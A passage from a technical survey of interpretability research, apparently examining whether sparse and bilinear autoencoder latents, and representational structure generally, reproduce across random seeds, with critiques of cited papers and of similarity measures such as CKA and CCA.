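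These runs may not have been independent. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from a ReLU autoencoder, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With tens of thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. If they did, runs from different seeds would probably agree less than these.

The runs with less data also seem to have had far fewer training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed, but they also used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. At 5 million tokens, that allows about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference.

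### The same method on a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents recurred far less often in their random GPT-2 than in the trained model, even though the architecture and autoencoder settings matched. This counts against the possibility that an autoencoder would produce recurring latents from any activations, whether or not the network had learned anything. The gap held over a wide range of cosine thresholds, so it does not depend on the choice of 0.7.

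This is good evidence that the stable latents, as a group, depend on what GPT-2 learned, but an individual latent could still recur for a trivial reason, such as a very common token.

### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents of different runs are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They first use an entropy-based *effective rank* to estimate how many dimensions a group of atoms uses. In GPT-2, where d = 768, the effective rank was 0.65d (roughly 500 dimensions) for unstable latents, 0.59d (roughly 450) for those that never reappeared, and about 0.80d (roughly 620) for stable ones. The unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still far more than the two-dimensional plane that holds the weekdays.

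Effective rank also depends on sample size. For example, 768 random directions in 768 dimensions have an effective rank of about 0.80d, so a value of 0.80d need not indicate any structure among the stable latents. The gap between the groups is still meaningful because Gerasimov and colleagues compared samples of equal size.

Their second measure is cross-run explained variance, the share of the variance in one run's atoms that the leading r dimensions of another run's atoms capture. They report that the leading subspace from one run describes another run's unstable atoms accurately. However, a random subspace would capture 59% on average at r = 450 but only 1.3% at r = 10, so the evidence has to come from agreement at low rank. The paper's Appendix F includes a random baseline for a simulation but not for GPT-2.

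One run has about 1,600 unstable latents. If their atoms were random directions, their leading 77 dimensions would capture about 24% of their own squared length but only 10% of the squared length of another run's unstable atoms, so the within-run and cross-run curves would be clearly separated. In GPT-2 the two curves are close, which is evidence against purely random atoms.

Activations vary more along some directions than others, and every autoencoder trained on them will tend to place atoms along those directions. Two runs could share their leading directions for this reason alone, so a suitable baseline would be random atoms with the same covariance as the activations.

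Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the unstable latents it finds with how often the latents it labels unstable really are, was 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the definition of unstable. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. The classifier did almost as well on runs it had not been trained on. Unstable latents therefore lie in a region that recurs across runs and differs from where the other latents lie.

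Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability by simulating activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Twenty of these directions lay in one plane, and each activation was the sum of eight directions. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly across seeds, but latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The subspace these latents spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

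Rotation within the plane does not explain the low reappearance probability. If the threshold was 0.7, as in the main experiment, and the second run had 20 random atoms in the plane, a first-run atom in the plane would have a match 99.7% of the time. Even four atoms at right angles would be enough to match any direction in the plane. Many of the learned latents must therefore lie well outside it, perhaps because they mix its directions with others. The simulation shows that crowding many concepts into a plane can make latents unstable, but it does not show that different runs choose different axes for that plane.

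Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish this mechanism for every unstable latent. The evidence supports a broad region that recurs across runs. The GPT-2 analysis pools all unstable latents, so it cannot establish whether small subspaces also recur. Testing that would require grouping the latents for a concept such as the weekdays in each run and comparing the planes they span across runs.

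### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know from a single run which latents are likely to reappear in others. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK autoencoders for each of three values of k on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none, and excluded latents with a match in only one.

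To predict whether a latent is stable, a classifier used six statistics from a single run, including how often the latent fires and how much it improves reconstruction. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, was 0.869. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610, and guessing would give 0.5.

The best single predictor, at 0.816, was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine between a latent's atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A latent's contribution to reconstruction was nearly as predictive, at 0.802, which is consistent with the masking test on GPT-2.

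Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate the atoms. To check whether crowded latents were simply being matched to neighbours of their true counterparts, they compared the tokens on which matched latents fired. The median correlation between a stable latent and its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matching therefore seems to have paired most stable latents with their true counterparts.

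This check provides evidence against an explanation based on shared subspaces, as Lim and colleagues say, but only for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues use shared subspaces to explain the latents that fail to match, which the check does not cover.

Training the classifier still requires labels from several runs, but the labels can come from a different network. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for one trained on Pythia-160M's own labels. On GPT-2, rescaling the statistics to suit that network raised the Pythia-70M classifier's score from 0.414 to 0.772.

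Lim and colleagues also found that stability falls as k rises, with 64%, 56% and 3% of latents stable at k = 64, 128 and 256. The drop from k = 64 to k = 128 is consistent with the gradual decline on GPT-2. The collapse at k = 256 seems to have a different cause, because 69% of those latents were dead. Lim and colleagues conclude that dead latents do not explain the collapse, since only about 16% of the latents that fired were stable. But when most latents are dead, training has probably gone wrong in ways that affect the surviving ones too.

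All of these seed comparisons used the same training data order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes runs easier to match, so agreement between fully independent reruns might be lower than these percentages.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from independently seeded autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 latents that had the highest reappearance probabilities. After about 2 million tokens of further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. It scored slightly higher on two of four tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and slightly lower on the other two.

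Pooling requires several training runs instead of one, and some latents became less stable during the further training. The high stability is partly a result of selecting stable latents, so a stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them. Pooling may also discard an entire multi-dimensional subspace if different runs represent it with different latents, because only the stable latents are kept.

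Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the squared weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met their strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents live at k = 40. At these rates, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the rise in their share.

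Stability without the penalty was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% stable at k = 64 on the same layer of the same model. They used a dictionary half the size and may have trained for a different length of time. In their runs, the stable share of labelled latents rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after 1 billion. The penalty may therefore have compensated for problems that longer training or a smaller dictionary would also have solved. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a smaller effective dictionary, but they did not test this.

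They also reported better *steering*, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change the text a model generates. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. These rates include only latents with a valid automatic explanation. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. Counting the other 115 as failures would reduce the second rate to 8.0%, which is not clearly better than 6.3%.

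Another approach orders the latents, which limits how freely they can be swapped or mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a method by Sophie Wang and coauthors that trains increasingly long prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation. HierarchicalTopK uses a related idea. In the comparison on GPT-2, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

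*Archetypal* autoencoders tie each atom to typical examples from the training data. They come from research on image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get them to reconstruct competitively on text. If every run uses the same examples, some of the agreement between runs will come from that constraint. Training archetypal autoencoders on a random network would help measure how much. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving low-variance directions more weight in the loss, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

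### Should every run find the same latents?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency across runs should be a standard criterion for judging sparse autoencoders. Their practical reasons are strong. If latents were consistent, researchers could reuse the labels they write for them, and others could replicate an experiment that removes or amplifies one. Outsiders would also have more reason to trust latents that a company published from private data if those latents had appeared in several runs.

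They also argue that high consistency is achievable, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This score is the average absolute cosine after Hungarian matching, not the share of latents that recur. In Lim and colleagues' runs on Pythia-70M, the average best-match cosine was 0.79 and 64% of latents were stable. The results in the optimistic and pessimistic papers may therefore be more similar than their conclusions suggest.

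Song and colleagues' theoretical argument relies on the *spark condition*, under which two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same activation. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, they must contain the same atoms, apart from order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes autoencoders towards meeting these requirements.

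Real autoencoders do not meet the theorem's conditions. The best TopK autoencoder in the GPT-2 comparison left about 10% of the variance unexplained, and with 16,384 latents and k = 64, the theorem's set of activations would need about 10³⁶³ members. A set that large is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with 16 directions in eight dimensions and k = 3, the theorem's set has 940,800 members, but TopK reached a score of 0.97 with 50,000. A standard ReLU autoencoder scored only 0.63 in this simulation, although it ranked above TopK on GPT-2, so results from this ideal setting may not carry over to language models.

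A more basic problem is that the guarantee can fail for multi-dimensional concepts, such as a ring tiled by several atoms. If three atoms lie in one plane, with no two on the same line, each is a weighted sum of the other two. An activation along the first atom then has one code with a single active latent and another with two, which breaks the spark condition for any k of at least 2. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues has a related limit, since more data makes two runs converge only if all the best solutions contain the same latents.

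Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that consistency would be enough. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. When they transferred latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some added information missing from the smaller dictionaries, which were therefore incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which suggests that latents are often not atomic.

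Their paper also gives a simpler example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one learns nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary needs only one active latent per object instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it. Every seed could produce the same nine latents, but "blue square" would still be a combination of two simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, or looking for canonical units by other means.

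Song and colleagues accept that consistency is only a prerequisite for a canonical set. The remaining disagreement is over how much effort to put into consistency. Reporting it is clearly worthwhile, because a claim about an individual latent means little if the latent appears in only one run. Training for it is riskier, because one can achieve perfect consistency without learning anything new about the network, for instance by reusing the same seed. If a concept occupies a plane, no pair of axes is more correct than another. Forcing every run to choose the same pair would make an arbitrary choice look like a discovery, whereas comparing the planes would test what the runs have in common.

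## Do bilinear autoencoders agree with each other across runs?

Whole bilinear autoencoders agree closely with each other, but their individual latents agree much less. Only one published number comes from changing the analysis seed. Dooms and Gauderis report that basic autoencoders with different seeds have a Frobenius similarity of over 99%, but they don't give the number of seeds or the agreement between individual latents. The other results compare autoencoders that differ in sparsity penalty or type.

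| What varied | Autoencoders | Agreement of the whole | Agreement of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (Dooms and Gauderis) | basic | over 99% | not reported |
| Sparsity penalty, 0 to 1 (Dooms and Gauderis) | basic and ordered | about 98% at comparable sparsity, much lower between the densest and the sparsest | 0.5 to 0.6 (basic only) |
| Sparsity penalty, 0 to 1 (Dooms and colleagues) | several types, including composite | above 90% at similar sparsity | 15% to 50%, with composites varying most |
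| Type, at a penalty of 0.3 (Dooms and colleagues) | one type against another | still high | lower than within one type |

### What the numbers can and cannot settle

Dooms and colleagues measure how consistent autoencoders are "across runs" by comparing runs that differ "only in their sparsity penalty". Taken literally, this means that all the runs used the same seed and starting weights. Sharing starting weights makes latents more likely to match, as Paulo and Belrose suspected of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, while using different penalties makes them less likely to match. Two runs with different seeds but the same penalty could therefore share more than 15% to 50% of their latents' structure, or less.

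Agreement is lower between the densest and sparsest autoencoders, which also limits the claim that bilinear autoencoders recover one subspace. Dooms and Gauderis conclude that the sparsity penalty changes the behaviour of the whole autoencoder as well as its latents. The recovered subspace therefore depends partly on the penalty the analyst chooses, and the high agreement figures apply only to autoencoders with similar sparsity.

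In the 2025 results, individual latents score 0.5 to 0.6 between different autoencoders. This is fairly high, because latents overlap and even an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.8 with dense latents and 0.65 with sparse ones. Random atoms would score below 0.1 if the score is calculated the way it is described in words. But the score measures how concentrated the agreement is, so it cannot be converted into a count of recurring latents.

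Comparing matrices is also stricter than comparing directions, because it squares the cosine between two atoms. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold, have a cosine of 0.49 as matrices. So the 2026 range of 15% to 50% is not comparable with the share of latents that recur in sparse autoencoders. The range also depends on which formula the code used, since the printed formula does not measure agreement between runs.

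### Why the whole agrees so well

If the latents were unrestricted and there were no sparsity penalty, the best reconstruction would be a projection, as in PCA, onto the k directions of the lifted space along which X has the largest mean square. These directions span a unique subspace unless two of them tie at the cut-off. Without such a tie, the latents from any two runs close to the optimum would together span nearly the same subspace, whatever the seeds.

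The basic autoencoder has restricted latents and a penalty, so the argument applies to it only approximately. Still, the argument suggests that the 99% reflects training reliably approaching nearly the same solution in runs of about ten minutes, although both runs presumably read the same unshuffled text.

Autoencoders can agree in this way even when the activations contain no manifolds. Suppose the activations were normally distributed noise that varied equally along 180 directions and not at all along the others. Those directions have 16,290 distinct pairwise products, slightly fewer than the 16,384 latents in the 2025 autoencoder. Two autoencoders with unrestricted latents would both learn to reconstruct all these products, so they would agree almost completely, even though the noise contains no ring or cluster.

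The randomly initialized autoencoder in the 2026 heatmap wasn't trained on any data, so it can't show whether the trained autoencoders agree just because of how strongly Qwen's activations vary in each direction. A better comparison would be two autoencoders trained from different seeds on noise with the same mean and covariance as those activations. If they also agreed at 99%, the published figure would be little evidence that the original autoencoders find the same finer structure.

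Two runs can also have a high global score even if one misses individual structures that the other finds. If both maps were exact projections onto 16,384 dimensions, a similarity of 99% would allow the second run to miss about 164 of the first run's dimensions entirely. A plane in activation space needs only three dimensions in the lifted space, for x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, so the second run could completely miss 54 planes. With 8,192 latents and 90% similarity, it could miss 273.

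### The case for comparing only the whole

Dooms and Gauderis believe consistency of the autoencoder as a whole matters more than consistency of its individual latents. They point out that people who use linear models rarely insist on matching bases, because their tools give the same results in any basis. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has a privileged set of latents because its activation function acts on each latent separately. A bilinear autoencoder is linear in the lifted space, so rotating and combining its latents still gives quadratic latents with matrices one can analyze.

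In 2026, Dooms and colleagues went further, arguing that if different autoencoders recover the same structure through different decompositions, which decomposition is true matters less than which is interpretable and reconstructs competitively.

They refer to a more general framework by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. It treats interpretation as a search among explanations of a network that are faithful enough for the user's purposes, where the best explanation is the one with the shortest description. The description length is the length needed to describe the parts and how they connect, plus the length needed to relate those parts to human concepts. A decomposition with simpler parts is an improvement only if it reduces the first length by more than it increases the second.

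This reasoning works well for questions about the whole map. For example, a researcher who already knows the weekday plane from another method might ask how much of x₁² + x₂² an autoencoder retains. The answer depends only on WᵀW, so rotating the latents cannot change it, and two runs with nearly identical maps will usually give nearly identical answers.

It works less well for individual latents, because the training penalty is lower for some sets of latents than for others. Suppose one latent takes the values (1, 0) on two tokens and another takes (0, 1). Both have a Hoyer density of 0. Rotating the pair by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The reconstruction is the same, but both densities are now 1, so the penalty has gone from its minimum to its maximum.

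Quadratic latents in general can also be recombined freely, but the latents that researchers inspect are atomic or composite, and these can't be rotated arbitrarily. The sum of two atomic latents usually has rank 2, so it is no longer atomic. Rotating thousands of composite latents into one another would fill in the mixing matrix C, which training keeps 99.9% empty.

The framework's criterion of choosing shorter descriptions doesn't resolve the disagreement between seeds either, because two runs may produce dictionaries that are equally faithful and equally simple but have different latents. A researcher could reasonably use either dictionary to explore the network, but would need further evidence to claim that a particular latent is part of how the network organizes a concept.

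### The published plots show single latents

That distinction matters because every published plot shows a single latent or composite. The triangle for "new" and the circle for years in the 2025 paper came from the mixed autoencoder, but Dooms and Gauderis give a seed result only for the basic one. They don't report whether composites from different mixed autoencoders agree. They write that their approach "reproducibly reveals manifolds purely from the autoencoder's weights". The same weights do always give the same axes, but that doesn't show whether retraining would give similar ones.

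The 2026 viewer shows the composites of one autoencoder, and composites are the type whose latents agree least across runs. That autoencoder received eight times the standard amount of training, which may have made its latents more stable, but Dooms and colleagues report no comparison with a second run of that length.

Composites can have low agreement even when their subspaces are the same. Suppose two composites have the same two eigenvectors, but the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2 in one run and 0.2 and 1 in the other. The cosine between their matrices is only 0.38, although both cover the same plane and plotting the same tokens in it would show the same ring.

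A higher cosine can come with a worse result. If one composite computes x₁² + x₂² and the other x₁² + x₃², the cosine is 0.5, but the planes share only one direction, so a ring in the first plane would look like a line in the second. Both values fall within the range of 15% to 50%, so agreement at that level does not show whether a plot would reproduce with another seed.

### How to test whether a single manifold returns

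Dooms and colleagues report no sweep over seeds, and the Dooms and Gauderis project page for the 2025 work adds no later seed results. The missing test would have five steps:

1. Train composite autoencoders on the same layer with the same settings but different seeds.
2. Choose composites from one run before looking at the others. Include a random sample as well as the ones with attractive plots. For each, keep the three eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues as the columns of Uᵢ.
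3. In every other run, find the composite j with the highest subspace overlap by the viewer's formula, ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖²/√(rᵢrⱼ).
4. Compare the overlap with what one would expect by chance.
5. Project the same tokens onto both subspaces and compare the resulting point clouds.

Computing time is not a serious obstacle. At 15 minutes per run, training 96 standard composite autoencoders, the number of runs Gerasimov and colleagues used, would take 24 hours on one consumer graphics card. A second set of runs, with the text shuffled differently in each, would show how much of the agreement depends on a shared data order.

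With three eigenvectors on each side, the average overlap by chance is 0.003, and the best of 8,192 random candidates would reach about 0.011. Real composites could easily exceed both values for uninteresting reasons. For example, if every composite included the direction of the average activation, any two would share one of their three directions and overlap by at least 0.33.

Two other comparisons would be more informative. The first repeats the matching with autoencoders trained on noise that has the same mean and covariance as the activations. The second compares the chosen composite's best match in another run with its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary. If the match is no closer than the neighbour, it doesn't show that both runs learned the same composite.

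A composite might also return in pieces. Suppose run 1 learns (x₁² + x₂²)/√2, while run 2 learns x₁² and x₂² separately. Each of run 2's latents has an overlap of only 0.71 with the composite, but together they contain all of it. To detect this, one can scale Wᵢ to length one and add up its squared overlaps with every latent in run 2:

Σⱼ ⟨Wᵢ, W′ⱼ⟩²

In this example the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If run 2's map is close to a projection, the sum is the share of the composite that run 2 retains. A value near 1 without a good single match would mean that run 2 represents the same quadratic function with different latents. This would support comparing the whole, but it would also make the original plot one of several possible views. A value near 0 would mean that run 2 retains almost none of the composite.

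The last step is to compare the shapes. The comparison should use the same tokens for both runs, without weighting them by activation strength, because each run's weights would emphasise different tokens. Two plots of the same composite may be rotated or mirrored relative to each other, so one finds the rotation or reflection that brings the second cloud closest to the first (*Procrustes alignment*) and measures the remaining squared distance between matching points. For a concept with known values, such as the weekdays, one can also check whether the average positions of the seven days keep their order around the ring.

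This step can reveal differences that the overlap score hides. For example, a ring might lie entirely in the plane of e₁ and e₂, while a second run's plane shares e₁ but has its other direction tilted 60° away from e₂. With two eigenvectors per composite, the overlap is 0.625, and the ring becomes an ellipse half as wide as it is long, with its points still in order. If the tilt is 90°, the overlap falls only to 0.5, but the ring collapses into a line.

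## Does the structure survive retraining the network itself?

Retraining a network gives its activation space new axes, so the angle between a plane in one network and a plane in another is meaningful only after aligning the two spaces. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls this lack of correspondence a key challenge in analysing hidden representations.

The two networks can still process the same text, so a researcher can run n tokens through both and store the activations as the rows of two tables, X and Y, where row i in each table comes from the same token. Each column shows how one entry of the activations varies over the n tokens, so columns from different networks can be compared directly. The measures below all use such paired tables, usually after subtracting each column's mean.

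### Measures for two sets of axes

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible, then the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets of columns, in a space with one axis per token. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the correlations, so CCA cannot distinguish a ring from a long, thin ellipse. It also gives tiny, noisy directions as much weight as large ones. If there are no more tokens than columns, it normally finds perfect correlations even between unrelated noise.

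*SVCCA* (Raghu et al., 2017) reduces each table to its leading principal components and then applies CCA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps ten components on each side and averages the squared correlations, which gives the projection overlap of two ten-dimensional subspaces. Dropping the other components removes much of the noise, but it also removes any concept in the eleventh component.

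*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares tokens with each other instead of matching directions. In its linear form it has three steps:

1. Compute K = XXᵀ, the n by n table of dot products between the centred activations of every two tokens in the first network.
2. Compute L = YYᵀ for the second network.
3. Take the cosine between the two tables: CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖‖L‖).

*MIPIC* (2026) gives an equivalent formula with the centring written out. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* prints the linear version with both norms in the denominator squared, so a network compared with itself would generally not score 1. CKA uses the same squared correlations between principal components as SVCCA, but multiplies each by the variances of the two components.

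*Procrustes alignment* rotates or reflects one set of points, X, to fit another, Y. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the rotation or reflection R that brings XR closest to Y is exactly UVᵀ. When X and Y are both scaled to length one, the sum of the singular values in Σ measures their similarity, and 1 means a perfect fit. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the need for matched points and equal dimensions among the method's limitations, but networks that differ only in their seed can meet both requirements.

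*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of tokens in each network, then correlates the two tables of distances. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, the choice of distance determines which changes the comparison ignores. Correlating the ranks of the distances also ignores any stretching that keeps them in the same order.

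A few high-variance directions can largely determine most of these scores. Suppose each network has one normally distributed direction with a standard deviation of 10, and a ring in two other directions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The table gives the scores for many tokens in two opposite cases.

| Measure | What it ignores | Large direction shared, rings unrelated | Large direction unrelated, ring shared |
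|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average squared correlation | any invertible linear map | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| SVCCA, keeping 98% of the variance | invertible linear maps of the kept components, and everything in the others | 1 | 0 |
| CKA | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Procrustes similarity, centred and scaled | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 0.98 | 0.02 |
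| RSA, correlation of squared distances | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

CKA is near 1 when the rings have nothing in common and near 0 when they are identical. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly notes that even exactly aligned representations need not have high raw CKA or RSA scores, because unequal scaling and duplicated features affect both measures. A whole-layer score is therefore weak evidence about one small manifold, and testing the ring requires isolating it before the comparison.

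### The dispute over subspace match

An early result suggested that retrained networks share very little. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, trained image classifiers of several designs, with five seeds for each, and compared the same layer across seeds. Their measure, *subspace match*, treats each neuron as a vector of its outputs over all the inputs. Two sets of neurons match if each vector in either set differs from some weighted sum of the vectors in the other by at most a fraction ε of its own length.

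To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all neurons in both layers, deletes those that fail the condition and repeats until none fail. The score is the share of neurons that remain. This share was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shared images and labels.

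The cutoff makes this a harsh test. Suppose each neuron's activation vector has a component in a direction that the other network lacks, and that component is 40% as long as the whole vector. With ε = 0.3, every neuron misses the cutoff and the score is zero, even though the shared part accounts for 84% of each vector's squared length. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really differed or the measure was poor.

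Johnson (2019) argued in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* that the measure was at fault. He described two small networks that he said had identical outputs and isomorphic hidden representations, but no match between their hidden layers. The printed weights and inputs don't give this result. Both hidden neurons in the first network output (1, 0), while those in the second output (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three of the four neurons match, so the score is 0.75, and the networks' final outputs differ.

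"Isomorphic" is also too weak a standard. It only means that the two spans have the same number of dimensions, so any two lines are isomorphic. Johnson was probably right to distrust a score of zero, but the all-or-nothing cutoff is a better reason to distrust it.

Researchers came to rely mostly on graded measures of similarity. Simon Kornblith and coauthors proposed one of these, CKA, for neural networks in 2019, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes it as a dominant tool. Results for image networks also became more encouraging. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites a 2021 study by Adrián Csiszárik and coauthors in which a rotation aligned the later layers of convolutional networks trained from different seeds as accurately as a general linear map did.

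### Similarity that arises by chance

Graded scores have the opposite weakness, since they can be high for unrelated data. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA rises with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. For independent noise that varies equally in all directions, the chance level is about d/(d + n). With d = 1,024, that is 0.09 for 10,000 tokens, 0.50 for 1,024 tokens, and 0.99 for the average positions of seven weekdays. A high CKA between two sets of weekday averages in the full activation space would therefore be almost no evidence that their structure is similar.

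To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of Y, so each token is paired with the wrong partner, and recompute the score 200 times. A score counts only if it exceeds a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely reach, and they rescale the excess to (score − τ)/(1 − τ). The method works for any similarity measure, but it doesn't solve the problem of large directions. In the example with unrelated rings, the large shared direction is real, so the score stays close to 1 after the correction.

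*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) addresses the sampling problem by replacing CKA with a related distance that has an unbiased estimator, a formula that gives the true value on average when applied to samples. The paper proves that CKA has no such estimator.

### Language models trained from several seeds

The studies of language models mostly cover small networks and compare different things. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read properties such as part of speech from the activations of their Pythia models. The classifiers' performance changed in similar ways across seeds as the models trained, and the team concluded that the representations remain similar. But the same information can be equally easy to read from two networks that arrange it differently. The study's principal angles compare successive checkpoints of one run, not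 runs with different seeds.

The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately between seeds. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that next-token predictions from different seeds first converge during training and then diverge. They slowly converge again in larger models but not in the smallest ones. Predictions agree more reliably for frequent tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words.

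Few individual neurons recur across networks trained from different seeds. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared neuron activations in five such GPT-2 models over 5 million tokens in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly mixed version of the same layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. After 300,000 training steps, 5.7% of neurons were universal by this definition. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

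The mixed layer normally spans the same subspace as the original, so subtracting its correlation largely removes agreement that comes from the subspace alone. The other 94% of neurons may therefore still lie in a shared subspace. Nandan and colleagues report that switching off the universal neurons in GPT-2's MLPs changes its predictions substantially, while switching off the other 94% changes them very little. The second result is hard to believe and needs an independent check.

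In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens a token draws information from. They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each smaller variant and five for each 12-layer one. A head's attention pattern is a table with one row and one column per token, so its axes are the same in every network. For each head, they found the most similar pattern in the same layer of every other run and averaged the cosine similarities.

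In one eight-layer model, the average cosine fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in middle layers were generally the least stable. Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks weights differently during training, made heads in deeper models much more stable and hardly affected prediction quality. How much structure recurs across network seeds therefore depends partly on how the network is trained.

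The cosines have a high chance level because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If two unrelated heads each put all their attention on one randomly chosen token per row, their expected cosine is 0.46 for a five-token prompt and 0.09 for a fifty-token prompt. This drop in the chance level could explain part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found for longer prompts.

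They also compared the *residual stream*, the running activation to which every layer adds its output, and found it consistently more stable than the heads. This is encouraging for manifolds, since most of the structures in earlier sections lie in such activations. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosines, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. CKA could also be high because the networks share a few high-variance directions, even if smaller structures differ.

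Evidence on the latents of sparse autoencoders is thinner. Nandan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Michael Lan and coauthors that found significant alignment between autoencoder latents from different language models, but such models differ in more than their seeds. Even comparing networks trained with the same recipe means changing the network seed and usually the analysis seed too. A study of retrained networks should first measure how often latents reappear when only the analysis seed changes, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, because this rate is a natural ceiling for agreement between networks.

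A subspace can also recur across seeds even though the network hardly uses it. Belrose and Scherlis compared weight subspaces across seeds in a small digit classifier. The subspaces covered about 3,000 of the 4,810 dimensions and overlapped far more than random ones, but moving the trained weights along these directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images. The overlap seems to come from parts of the input that the images don't use, such as pixels that rarely vary, so it isn't evidence of a shared concept.

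### Aligning networks without paired inputs

All of these comparisons rely on knowing which activations belong together. Pairs may be missing if, for example, two organisations can share activations but not the private data behind them. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, a paper from November 2026, work out when alignment is still possible. They assume that:

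- the data lie near a smooth, connected surface of limited size and cover all of it;
- any noise is small enough that each observation has one nearest point on the surface, which is the point it came from;
- each model assigns every point on the surface its own representation, and the mapping is smooth in both directions.

The distance between two representations can be measured as the length of the shortest path along the data surface between the corresponding data points. These distances are the same for both models, even if one has stretched its coordinates. Without pairs of representations known to come from the same input, a researcher can only look for a map between the models that preserves the distances and how often each region occurs. The correct map is the only such map exactly when the data have no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement of the surface leaves both the distances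 and the frequencies unchanged.

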